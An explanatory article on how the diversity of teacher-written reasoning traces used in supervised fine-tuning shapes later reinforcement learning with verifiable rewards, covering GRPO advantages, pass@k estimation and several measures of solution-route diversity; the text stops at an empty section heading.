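# Source diversity of distilled reasoning traces used before reinforcement learning

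## The two training stages and how their results are scored

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, sometimes thousands of words, before it answers. Developers usually start with a model already trained on general text and train it further in two stages. They first use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce worked solutions. They then use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts problems itself and is rewarded for attempts that an automatic check accepts. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the first stage, describes the combination as a common paradigm since the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025.

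The worked solutions mostly come from another model, called the teacher. The model that trains on them is the student, and the written chain of steps in each solution is a reasoning trace. Fine-tuning a student on a teacher's text is a form of distillation. A developer could also collect traces from several teachers, from people, or from the student itself. A student trained on only one teacher's traces may have fewer approaches to try in the second stage, which depends on the student trying different ones.

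### Fine-tuning on a teacher's traces

The first stage starts from a set of problems whose answers a program can check. The teacher writes one or more traces for each problem, and the checker discards those that fail. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (Zhang, Wu and Li, 2026), the fullest study of the subject so far, defines the checker as a function $V(x,y)$ that equals 1 if trace $y$ solves problem $x$ and 0 if it does not. For mathematics, the checker looks at the final answer. For Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a program can replay the moves. An answer check doesn't examine the steps in between, so a trace with a bad step still passes if its final answer is correct.

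Zhang and colleagues built one of their pools by having twelve open models answer the same prompts. The checker accepted 245,571 traces, and each student trained on 100,000 of them. There are usually more accepted traces than the training run will use, so someone has to choose which to keep. Many developers download published traces instead of generating their own. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) lists four such collections, Sky-T1, s1K, Bespoke-Stratos and OpenThoughts, and notes that smaller models can learn strong reasoning from such curated traces even without reinforcement learning.

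Fine-tuning adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the negative log-likelihood of the traces in the training set $\mathcal{D}$:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th of the trace's $T$ tokens (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one), and $p_\theta$ is the probability the student assigns to that token given the problem and everything written so far. A token assigned probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one assigned 0.1 adds 2.3. The target text is the trace followed by the answer. Almost all of the loss comes from the trace because it is very long and the answer is usually only a few tokens.

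This formula doesn't measure correctness. If the student puts probability on a next step that differs from the trace, the loss rises by the same amount whether or not that step would also have led to the answer. If every trace for some type of problem opens with the same move, the loss is lowest for a student that always opens with that move. If half the traces open one way and half another, the loss is lowest for a student that splits its probability evenly between the two.

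### Reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts

In the second stage the teacher's text drops out. The student writes its own attempts, the checker marks them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work and later, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts, applied at larger scale in DeepSeek-R1. For each problem the student samples a rollout group of $G$ attempts. Each attempt gets a reward $r_i$, which is 1 or 0 when the reward comes from a checker, and GRPO turns the reward into an advantage, given in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) as

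$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The group mean replaces the critic, a second network that older methods train to predict how well an attempt will go. The critic is typically as large as the model.

If two attempts in a group of eight are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts and lowers it for those in the incorrect ones, in proportion to these advantages. A correct attempt would have an advantage of +2.65 if it were the only correct one in the group, but only +1 if it were one of four. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages for problems on which nearly all attempts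 succeed or nearly all fail.

When all eight attempts earn the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning Arena* that such a group contributes nothing to the reward-driven update, however much its attempts differ in their reasoning. So only a mixed group, with at least one correct and one incorrect attempt, moves the student towards correct answers.

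GRPO also limits how fast the student changes in two ways. It clips the update, which removes the incentive to shift a token's probability far at once, and it penalizes drift from a reference model. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the reference model is the student at the end of fine-tuning. The teacher's traces can therefore affect reinforcement learning both by shaping what the student samples at the start and, through the penalty, by discouraging it from moving away from the fine-tuned model afterwards. The second effect is presumably weak, since Zhang and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.001 in most of their runs. The effect on sampling is more important because GRPO can only reward reasoning that the student writes. In most of their runs, a training step covers 128 problems with eight attempts at each. If a correct line of reasoning has a one in ten thousand chance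 of appearing in an attempt, it will almost never appear in the eight attempts at a problem.

### pass@1 and pass@k

Researchers score the result by sampling several answers to each test problem. Pass@1 is the average share of attempts that are correct, and pass@k, or coverage, is the share of problems the student solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

Two students can have the same pass@1 but very different pass@k scores when k is larger. Suppose a test has two problems. One student solves each problem half the time, while another always solves the first and never solves the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With four attempts per problem, the first student's expected pass@4 is about 94%, while the second's is still 50%. Measuring how many problems a student can solve at all therefore requires pass@k with multiple attempts.

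Measuring pass@k by drawing exactly $k$ answers and looking for a correct one gives a noisy result. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, dealt with this by drawing more samples than they needed (200 per problem, for values of $k$ up to 100) and working out what a random subset of size $k$ would have contained. If $N$ samples include $c$ correct ones, the estimate for one problem is

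$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

and the reported score is the average over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible $k$-sample subsets that contain no correct answer.

With 8 samples, 2 of them correct, and $k = 4$, there are $\binom{8}{4} = 70$ ways to choose four samples. Six samples are wrong, so $\binom{6}{4} = 15$ of those choices contain only wrong answers. The estimate is $1 - 15/70$, or 0.786. At $k = 1$ the same formula gives $1 - 6/8 = 0.25$, the plain success rate. Chen and colleagues show that computing the score directly from the success rate $p$, as $1 - (1 - p)^k$, is biased. This shortcut gives $1 - (1 - 0.25)^4 = 0.684$ here, and its scores are too low on average because the formula is concave in $p$.

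These scores depend heavily on sampling temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into each answer. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, so a comparison between two students is fair only if both sample in the same way. Researchers also tend to compute pass@1, pass@8 and pass@64 from a single batch of answers, which makes a lead at all three much weaker evidence than leads in three separate experiments would be. Zhang and colleagues make this point about their own figures.

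### Four meanings of "diversity"

People who write about training data use "diversity" for at least four properties, and an experiment that changes one can easily change another by accident.

Problem diversity is the range of tasks that the traces cover. Source diversity is the number of different teachers or people who wrote the traces. A route is a solution's sequence of reasoning steps, regardless of phrasing, and route diversity is how much those sequences differ. Wording diversity is how much the text differs.

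A small example shows how the last three differ. The problem is to count the two-digit numbers that contain at least one 7. The three traces below, from two invented teachers, are all correct.

| Trace | Written by | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teacher A | Ten numbers have 7 as the tens digit and nine have 7 as the units digit. 77 is in both groups, so 10 + 9 − 1 = 18. |
| 2 | Teacher B | From 70 to 79 there are 10. Then 17, 27 and so on up to 97 makes 9. That counts 77 twice, so take one away: 18. |
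| 3 | Teacher A | There are 90 two-digit numbers. Without a 7 there are 8 choices for the first digit and 9 for the second, so 72. 90 − 72 = 18. |

Traces 1 and 2 come from different sources and share hardly any phrases, but they take the same route, counting two overlapping groups and subtracting the overlap. Traces 1 and 3 come from the same teacher but take different routes, since trace 3 counts the numbers without a 7 and subtracts them from the total. Zhang and colleagues label mathematical solutions by strategy and have separate labels for these two routes, inclusion–exclusion and complement counting. A training set of traces 1 and 2 would therefore have more sources but fewer routes than a set of traces 1 and 3.

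The number of teachers is at best a proxy for the number of routes, and Zhang and colleagues treat it as one. The connection can be loose, since four of their twelve teachers are different sizes of the same model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. Wording is also a poor proxy. Solutions that take different routes nearly always use different phrases, but solutions that take the same route often do too. Zhang and colleagues compare the word pairs that two solutions share, and they state that the result is not a count of routes.

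Problem diversity has to be considered separately because it can fall when each problem gets more solutions. The trajectory budget is the number of example solutions used in fine-tuning. A budget of 50,000 allows one solution to each of 50,000 problems, or eight solutions to each of 6,250. More solutions per problem therefore means fewer problems, unless the experimenter also keeps the set of problems fixed. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied teacher diversity and problem diversity separately, crossing one, six or twelve teachers with puzzles from either 16 or 399 generators.

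### Why accuracy after fine-tuning cannot settle the question

With these pieces the question is easy to state. Fine-tune two copies of the same student on equally many traces from different sources, give both the same reinforcement learning, and test both on the same unseen problems. Does the trace source change what the second stage can reach? In symbols, with training sets $\mathcal{D}_1$ and $\mathcal{D}_2$ of equal size, it asks about

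$$\Delta_k = \mathbb{E}[\text{pass@}k \mid \text{SFT}(\mathcal{D}_1), \text{RL}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{pass@}k \mid \text{SFT}(\mathcal{D}_2), \text{RL}]$$

Zhang and colleagues use this difference to compare a varied selection of traces with a uniform one. The equal budget fixes the number of solutions but not their length. The SFT loss is a sum over tokens, so a teacher with longer traces supplies more training text under the same budget.

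Yu and colleagues warn against choosing a training set by the student's accuracy after the first stage, even though this would save the large amount of compute needed to run reinforcement learning for every candidate set. They write that researchers have designed most fine-tuning methods and data sets to score well straight after fine-tuning, and that a better score there does not necessarily mean a better start for reinforcement learning. Some of the work they review finds that early checkpoints from fine-tuning make better starting points than later ones.

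Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) give the most extreme demonstration in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*. They deliberately damaged the worked solutions in GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, varying the type of error, its place in the solution, the share of solutions damaged, and whether the trace, the final answer or both were wrong. This produced 361 training sets, including the clean one. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on each set and then ran GRPO. Before GRPO, average pass@2, their main measure of accuracy, fell from 43.61% with clean solutions to 13.80% when every solution was damaged, and the model trained on the worst set got almost no answers right. After GRPO, the average at every level of damage was about 60%, within half a percentage point of the clean result. The correlation between pass@$k$ before and after GRPO was practically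 zero for every $k$ from 1 to 32.

The zero correlation is somewhat doubtful because even the worst of the damaged sets ended only 1.83 points below the clean one after GRPO, and a correlation is hard to detect when one of the two quantities hardly varies. The model was also small, the problems were easy, and the reinforcement learning ran for 40,000 steps on the same kind of problem as the test. The result could even mean that traces do not matter, because enough reinforcement learning erases whatever the student learned from them.

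Another experiment by Misra and colleagues is evidence against that reading. They fine-tuned the model on just eight three-line traces, each a single addition with a wrong sum, and it reached 69.30% after GRPO. Starting from the full set of clean solutions led to 60.71%, and GRPO alone led to 35.00%. Eight traces in the same format with correct sums led to only 60.93%, so luck may account for part of the gap, but nearly all the other small sets of this kind, right or wrong, also led to higher scores than every one of the 361. The starting traces did affect the student's final score, and selecting them for the quality of their reasoning would have excluded the better ones.

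## How to tell whether two correct solutions really differ

To compare varied traces with uniform ones, a researcher needs to measure how much two solutions differ. The easiest way is to compare their words. Comparing their steps would be better, but a person or a program must first identify the steps, and every method for doing that produces some errors.

### Comparing the text

A bigram is a pair of neighbouring words. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of bigrams in two solutions, their Jaccard distance is

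$$d(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. The three traces about two-digit numbers containing a 7 show how badly this can go. Traces 1 and 2 take the same route but have no bigram in common, so their distance is 1. Traces 1 and 3 take different routes but share two bigrams ("digit and" and "= 18.") out of 49, so their distance is 0.96. The pair with the same route comes out slightly further apart.

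The result also depends on how much text goes in. Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on different selections of traces and compared the wording of their correct answers. One copy's answers were 17% further apart than the other's over the first 128 words, but only 6% further apart over the first 512. (The two figures cover different sets of questions.)

Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, compare short runs of characters instead of words, so that "add" and "adding" count as partly the same. They sample 256 answers to a problem, measure the overlap between each pair, group the answers whose overlap is above a threshold, and count each group as one unique solution. They interpret an increase in correct groups after fine-tuning as a sign that the model has learned new strategies. Character overlap can't establish this,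 because a model that has only learned new ways to phrase an old strategy could also produce more groups.

### Embedding the whole solution

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. This ought to solve the problem of wording, because two phrasings of the same idea should be close together.

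Cosine distance between full texts works poorly on long solutions to the same problem. *Reasoning Path Divergence* (Ju, Qin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding the constant term of a polynomial written as the sum of two products of quadratics. The quadratics have constant terms 1 and −2 in the first product, and −1 and 3 in the second. One solution multiplies everything out, collects terms and reads off the constant. The other multiplies only the constants in each product and adds −2 and −3 to get −5. The cosine distance between the two solutions is 0.015, which is at the 44th percentile of the 8,986 pairs that Ju and colleagues measured, so more than half of the pairs were further apart.

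Most of those distances were between 0 and 0.04. Ju and colleagues count this against the method, but a narrow range does no harm if the pairs are in the right order. The percentile is stronger evidence against the method. Two solutions to the same problem share its topic, its symbols and many of its numbers, so a different approach may only slightly change a vector that summarises thousands of words. Ju and colleagues also blame calculation details and narrative style, which affect the vector too.

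### From pairs of solutions to a whole set

These distances compare two solutions at a time, while a training set may hold eight or sixteen for one problem. Researchers often just average the distances over all pairs. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2023, instead estimates how many distinct items a set contains. It starts from a table $K$ of the similarities between all $n$ items, in which every item has a similarity of 1 with itself. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is

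$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

The eigenvalues add up to 1, so the sum in the exponent is the entropy of a probability distribution, and an eigenvalue of zero adds nothing. For two solutions with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$:

| Similarity | Eigenvalues | Entropy | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 2 |
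| 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.562 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 |

A set of three solutions, two identical and the third unrelated to them, scores 1.89. The score is slightly below 2 because one of the two distinct solutions appears twice and the other only once.

The Vendi score can be no better than the similarities in the table. If similarity is measured by shared bigrams, traces 1 and 2 count as two distinct solutions, even though they take the same route. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 13.81 for solutions that a model wrote for its own training and 10.95 for solutions distilled from QwQ-32B, a stronger model. These scores correspond to roughly fourteen and eleven distinct items, but what counts as distinct depends on the similarity function. The score can't exceed the number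 of items, so it is only safe to compare sets of equal size.

### Comparing what a model would learn

*Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung et al., 2025) proposed G-Vendi, which applies the Vendi score to gradients. A trace's gradient describes how training on that trace would change the model's parameters. If two traces have nearly the same gradient, a small training step on either would change the model in nearly the same way, however different the traces look. This makes gradient diversity an attractive measure for choosing training data.

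A full gradient has one number for every parameter, which means billions of them. Zhang and colleagues use a cheaper substitute when they compare their own method with this approach. They run each trace through OLMo3-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and average

$$W^\top (p_t - y_t)$$

over 128 token positions. Here $p_t$ holds the probabilities the model predicts for the next token, $y_t$ has a 1 for the token that actually follows and 0 for every other, and $W$ is the matrix that turns the model's last internal vector into a score for each token. The product is the gradient of the loss with respect to that internal vector. A token the model was almost sure of adds very little, and a surprising one can add a lot. The result is a vector of 4,096 numbers for each trace. Zhang and colleagues then pick traces whose vectors are far apart, without computing a Vendi score.

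This substitute is also sensitive to wording, because a model can give an unusual phrase as low a probability as an unusual step. The vectors depend on which model computes them, since a step that is probable under one model may be improbable under another. Also, 128 positions are a small part of a trace thousands of tokens long. The method took 64 to 92 GPU hours on pools of roughly two million traces.

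### Having a language model list the steps

Ju and colleagues' measure, Reasoning Path Divergence, compares the main steps of two solutions and looks for steps that appear in only one. A language model, Qwen3-14B, first rewrites each solution as a list of three to five short steps. The model is instructed to describe the method without the particular numbers, so a step might be "combine the individual rates", but "use a formula" would be too vague.

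An embedding model then turns each step into its own vector. Let $a_1,\dots,a_m$ be the steps of the solution with the shorter list and $b_1,\dots,b_n$ those of the other. The program finds the closest match in the longer list for each step in the shorter one and averages the distances:

$$D = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ \min_{j}\ \bigl(1 - \cos(a_i, b_j)\bigr)$$

Suppose the shorter list has three steps whose closest matches in the longer solution are at distances of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60. The first two steps also appear in the longer solution in slightly different words, the third is new, and the score is 0.25. The two solutions to the polynomial problem score 0.259, which puts them at the 87th percentile instead of the 44th.

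A second example from Ju and colleagues is less convincing. The problem asks for the largest $a$ such that $ax = x^3+1$ has a real solution. One solution differentiates $(x^3+1)/x$, and the other looks for the point where the line $y = ax$ touches the curve $y = x^3+1$. The pair scores 0.274, at the 90th percentile. But both solutions use a derivative to find the same point of contact, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that makes one method or two. (The question itself is faulty. A cubic equation has a real solution for every $a$, so there is no largest one. Ju and colleagues had no reference answers for their problems, which would have exposed this.)

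The formula ignores the order of the steps. It also ignores anything found only in the longer list, which Ju and colleagues want because a more detailed version of the same solution should score low. But a solution that repeats the shorter one and then solves the problem again by another method would also score low. When both lists have the same number of steps, as in the two examples, the algorithm treats whichever solution it receives first as the shorter one, so swapping them can change the score. Such ties must be common, since the lists have only three to five steps.

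Ju and colleagues tested the measure on 100 problems. They used each method to pick the two most different solutions to each problem. A judge, again Qwen3-14B, then decided whether the two used different strategies.

| How the pair was picked | Pairs judged different |
|---|---|
| At random | 27% |
| Embeddings of the full text | 40% |
| A language model choosing from summaries | 44% |
| Embeddings of whole summaries | 48% |
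| Reasoning Path Divergence | 53% |

The judge is the weak part of this test. On 100 pairs that people had already sorted, its labels matched theirs on 78, but it labeled 13 of the 50 same-route pairs as different. With that error rate, picking at random would score about 26% even if none of the random pairs differed. With another prompt, the same model found more than one strategy in only 42% of the problems in the wider pool, which is hard to reconcile with a method that finds a differing pair in 53% of a random sample of those problems. I trust the order of the methods more than the percentages, but even the order is uncertain at the top, since a five-point lead on 100 problems could easily be luck.

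One set of answers can also have more varied wording than another but less varied steps. This happened with two of the student models that Ju and colleagues fine-tuned. One model's answers scored higher for variety of wording (35.3 against 32.5 on a word-overlap scale) but slightly lower for variety of steps (15.2 against 15.6).

Preparing the data took Ju and colleagues about 1.7 seconds per solution. At that rate, two million solutions would take almost 1,000 hours.

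### Replacing the language model with fixed rules

Zhang and colleagues wanted a measure that would work on pools of that size. Their program gives each trace a fingerprint, a fixed-length list of numbers that describes how the reasoning proceeds. It processed 2.1 million solutions and made its selection in about three hours on one CPU node.

The program first splits the trace into steps at blank lines, sentence boundaries and linking words. It then gives each step a label, using the first rule that matches the text. The version for general reasoning traces has ten labels: setup, computation, deduction, verification, backtracking, exploration, backward reasoning, decomposition, commentary and conclusion. An invented trace for the two-digit problem might come out like this:

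| Step | Text | Label | Place in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | We want the two-digit numbers that contain a 7. | setup | root |
| 2 | 10 + 9 = 19. | computation | follows step 1 |
| 3 | Check: 77 is in both groups. | verification | side leaf on step 2 |
| 4 | So 19 is wrong, go back. | backtracking | returns to step 1 |
| 5 | Try counting the numbers without a 7. | exploration | opens a branch |
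| 6 | 8 × 9 = 72, and 90 − 72 = 18. | computation | continues the branch |
| 7 | The answer is 18. | conclusion | follows step 6 |

Next, the program counts how often each label follows each other label. In this trace, one computation leads to a verification and the other to a conclusion, so each transition accounts for half of the moves out of a computation. The program also builds the tree in the last column. An ordinary step extends the current line of reasoning, a verification attaches to it without extending it, an exploration starts a new branch, and a backtracking step attaches to an earlier point. A trace that goes straight to the answer produces a single line, while one with several false starts produces a tree with many branches.

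All this goes into one list of numbers. For RLVE, a collection of puzzle generators with automatic checkers, the program uses 18 labels and the list has 1,373 entries. Of these, 159 describe features such as label frequencies, step lengths and the position of each kind of step in the trace. Another 1,150 describe the transitions and the tree, and the other 64 are yes-or-no entries for patterns such as decomposition or circular reasoning.

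These numbers have very different scales, so a step length in the hundreds would swamp a frequency below 1. The program therefore standardises each feature $f_j$ using its mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ over the whole pool, and cuts off extreme values:

$$z_j = \text{clip}\left(\frac{f_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j},\ -5,\ 5\right)$$

The yes-or-no entries for RLVE stay as they are. Last, the program scales $z$ to length 1, multiplies it by a fixed random matrix $P$, and scales the result to length 1 again. For general reasoning traces, this random projection shortens the list from 631 or 1,738 numbers, depending on the collection, to 96. A random projection roughly preserves the distances between vectors, and comparing millions of traces takes much less compute when the vectors are shorter. The distance between two routes is then the straight-line distance between their fingerprints,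 which an algorithm can use to select traces that are far apart or close together.

### What the calibration shows

Zhang and colleagues selected two sets of 50,000 RLVE solutions from the same pool, one for variety and one for similarity. To check that the sets differed as intended, they measured the distance between solutions to the same problem within each set. On the transition and tree features, the average distance was 23 in the diverse set and 9.8 in the similar set, a ratio of about 2.3. The ratio was also 2.3 on the 159 other continuous features.

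These figures come from standardised features before any projection. Zhang and colleagues standardised each set by its own spread, which stretches the similar set if it started with less spread. The gap would probably be larger on a common scale.

Pattern entropy was 4.9 bits in both sets. It measures how many of the 64 yes-or-no patterns the solutions to a problem use, and how evenly. 4.9 bits is equivalent to using about 30 patterns equally often. So the diverse set doesn't contain more kinds of reasoning behaviour, at least as the rules define them. Its solutions combine much the same behaviours in different orders and proportions, with different branches.

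Part of this result was bound to happen, because the algorithm chose the diverse set for large distances between fingerprints. But it chose from the whole pool, so it could have reached a wide spread just by taking solutions to very different puzzles. The calibration shows that solutions to the same puzzle are also further apart in the diverse set than in the similar one. The comparison is not perfectly matched, since it covers 5,910 problems in the diverse set and 10,482 in the similar one, and some kinds of puzzle may lead to more varied solutions.

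The distance between fingerprints doesn't measure the number of methods, as Zhang and colleagues say, so a distance 2.3 times larger doesn't mean 2.3 times as many methods. Two solutions can use the same method and still have distant fingerprints if one goes straight to the answer and the other checks every line and backtracks twice. Traces 1 and 3 use different methods but could have similar fingerprints, because both consist of a few short calculations and a conclusion, and none of the ten labels distinguishes subtracting an overlap from subtracting a complement.

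### When a teacher's style looks like a route

The rules for RLVE identify steps by their wording. If one teacher habitually writes "let me check" before a calculation, the program may record it as a verification, while recording another teacher's unannounced check as an ordinary computation. The fingerprints for published trace collections also include text length and the positions of marker words. Differences in writing habits can therefore look like differences in solution route, so choosing traces with diverse fingerprints from a pool with several teachers may partly select for diverse styles.

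Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the distances can reflect wording, and they list checking the RLVE fingerprint against annotated routes as future work. A simple test would be to measure how often a trace's nearest neighbour, among solutions to the same problem, comes from the same teacher. A rate near chance would largely rule out the concern about wording, but a rate well above chance could mean that the teachers differ in either style or method.

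Their fingerprint for OMEGA, a mathematics benchmark, partly solves this problem. It relies mostly on annotations that come with each solution, such as "factor", "substitute" or "count", and on the strategy labels. Only 13 of its 323 numbers come from cue words. The strategy labels, if correct, would separate traces 1 and 3.

### Routes that a program can replay

In a few tasks, a checker can follow the steps of a solution without interpreting any prose. Two Sokoban traces with the same moves solve the puzzle in the same way, even if the surrounding text differs. Zhang and colleagues also use a task in which the model works out the final state of a short program, and a checker can execute each step.

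Even with an exact record of each solution, we still have to choose which moves to compare. In a box-pushing puzzle, a player who walks up and then left reaches the same square as one who walks left and then up. These count as two routes if we compare every move, but as one if we compare only the box pushes.

Some features of Zhang and colleagues' Sokoban fingerprint describe how the trace travels over the board and handles the boxes. Others describe how the text reconstructs the board, for example by repeating coordinates or rereading the walls. Two traces with identical moves can therefore have different fingerprints. Zhang and colleagues suggest counting the distinct routes among a student's attempts at the same problem, before and after reinforcement learning. They consider replayable tasks like Sokoban the natural place to do this, but have not yet done it.

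## What a student model takes over from one teacher and from several

If every trace had a reliable label for its solution route, the traces for a problem could be summarized as a list of routes and how often each occurs. A student trained on traces from several teachers would learn a mixture of their habits. How much the mixture adds depends on how different the teachers are and how closely the student copies them.

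### The mixture and its entropy

Let $q(y)$ be the share of traces for a problem that take route $y$, and $p(y)$ the probability that the student takes it. The average loss from the choice of route is

$$-\sum_y q(y)\log p(y) = H(q) + D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The first term, $H(q)$, is the entropy of the data, which training can't change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the student's probabilities match the data and positive otherwise. Training can therefore lower the loss only by bringing the student closer to the data.

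This penalty is larger for leaving out a route that the traces take than for keeping an unnecessary one. If the traces take two routes equally often and the student gives one of them a probability of 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits (using base-2 logarithms). If all the traces take one route and the student splits its probability evenly between two, the divergence is 1 bit.

With several teachers, $q$ is the average of the teachers' distributions $q_i$, weighted by the share $w_i$ of the traces that each one wrote. The traces aren't labeled by teacher, so an ideal student has to infer from the text so far which teacher it is following. For example, with two teachers and equal shares, if teacher A is nine times as likely as teacher B to produce the text so far, the student should continue like A with probability 0.9. A single attempt would therefore tend to settle into one teacher's approach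 early, while different attempts could follow different teachers.

The entropy of the mixture splits into two parts:

$$H\Bigl(\sum_i w_i q_i\Bigr) = \sum_i w_i H(q_i) + \text{JSD}(q_1,\dots,q_d)$$

The first part is the average entropy within teachers. The second is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, which measures how much a trace's route reveals about who wrote it. For $d$ equally weighted teachers it is at most $\log_2 d$ bits, or 1 bit for two teachers and 3.58 for twelve. Here is an example with three routes:

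| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Teacher B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| Equal mixture | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 1.37 |

The divergence is 0.9 bits because 90% of the traces follow route 1 or route 3, and either route gives 1 bit of information about which teacher wrote the trace. Route 2 gives none. If teacher B used each route as often as teacher A, the divergence would be zero and the mixture would have 0.47 bits of entropy, no more than either teacher alone.

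A mixture always has at least the average entropy of its teachers, but it can have less than the most varied teacher. If one teacher uses the three routes equally often (1.58 bits) and another always uses route 1 (0 bits), their equal mixture has 1.25 bits, so adding the second teacher makes the data less varied. Unequal shares also lower the maximum divergence. If 90% of accepted traces come from one of two teachers, perhaps because it solves more problems, the divergence can't exceed 0.47 bits.

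The calculation also has to be done separately for each problem. If only teacher A's traces pass the checker on geometry and only teacher B's on algebra, the student can learn to use A's approach for geometry and B's for algebra. Its attempts at any one problem would then be no more varied than one teacher's, even though the training set as a whole looks varied.

### Teachers that resemble each other

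Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your thoughts tell who you are*, tested how well a program could tell apart the traces of 12 open reasoning models, two models at a time. A language model reads two traces for the same question and describes the features that distinguish them. It then marks which of these features occur in other traces, and a simple classifier learns to predict from the marks which model wrote a trace. When the classifier gets a trace wrong, the language model proposes more features. The classifier was 80–100% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, when the two models differed substantially in size, base model or specialism.

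These accuracies imply a minimum divergence. For two equally common models, an accuracy of $a$ means that the traces carry at least $1 - h(a)$ bits about which model wrote them, where $h(a)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $a$. That is 0.28 bits at 80% and 1 bit at 100%. However, the bound covers everything in the traces, including habits unrelated to the choice of method. Chen and colleagues found that smaller models tended to reason in circles, and a student has little need for that kind of variety. They also found that a code-specialised model occasionally used Python functions for mathematics problems, which is closer to a difference in method.

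The classifier was less accurate at telling apart models with a common ancestor, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and QwQ-32B, which both descend from Qwen models. This suggests that they reason more alike, although the classifier may have missed some differences. Shared ancestry probably matters in Zhang and colleagues' pool of twelve teachers, because four of them are DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models that learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces. If those four wrote identically and all twelve contributed equally, differences between teachers could add at most 2.92 bits, down from 3.58. The real loss is presumably smaller, since the four differ in size.

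Choosing teachers from different companies may not be enough either. *Towards Understanding the Cognitive Habits of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that some models from different families, such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, have similar reasoning habits. One possible reason is that both went through GRPO, perhaps on similar problems. Another is that newer models are trained on internet text that includes the output of older ones. Confirming either explanation would require details of the models' training. The finding is compatible with high classification accuracy, since two models can check their work equally often and still differ in ways that identify them.

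### Why the student may not learn the whole mixture

Many training sets have only one trace per problem, so the student can learn that a problem has two routes only from similar problems. Suppose half the problems of some type come with one opening and half with another. A student that treats these problems alike has a loss of 1 bit for each opening, which it can reduce to zero by memorising which opening belongs to which problem.

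With each epoch (pass through the training set), it becomes easier for the student to memorise which opening goes with which problem. On a new problem, a student that has learned these associations might strongly favour one opening for no good reason. Its answers could then look varied across a test even though its attempts at each problem all begin the same way. Reinforcement learning compares attempts at the same problem, so variety across problems does not make up for a lack of variety within each one.

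Matsutani and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for five epochs on s1K-1.1, a small published collection with one trace per problem, and counted groups of similar answers among 256 samples for each test problem. The average number of correct groups rose from 4.4 to 6.9 on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, and from 15.1 to 27.6 on problems from the easier AMC. So a student's correct answers can become more varied, at least in wording, even with one trace per problem. But the average number of incorrect groups more than doubled on both tests, rising from 88.2 to 188.9 on the AIME.

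A small student may also lack the capacity to copy its teachers. Qwen3-32B is the teacher of the smaller Qwen3 models, but Chen and colleagues could tell it from the smallest, which has 0.6 billion parameters, with 80–93% accuracy. Accuracy was lower for larger students, so they resembled their teacher more closely.

A mixture of teachers is presumably harder to copy than a single teacher. The lopsided penalty pushes a student to give some probability to every route in the data, even if it can't keep them apart. It might then start with teacher A's plan and follow it with a step that only makes sense in teacher B's. These mixed attempts would make the student's output more varied without giving it another way to solve the problem.

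### Tracing a student's sentences to its teacher

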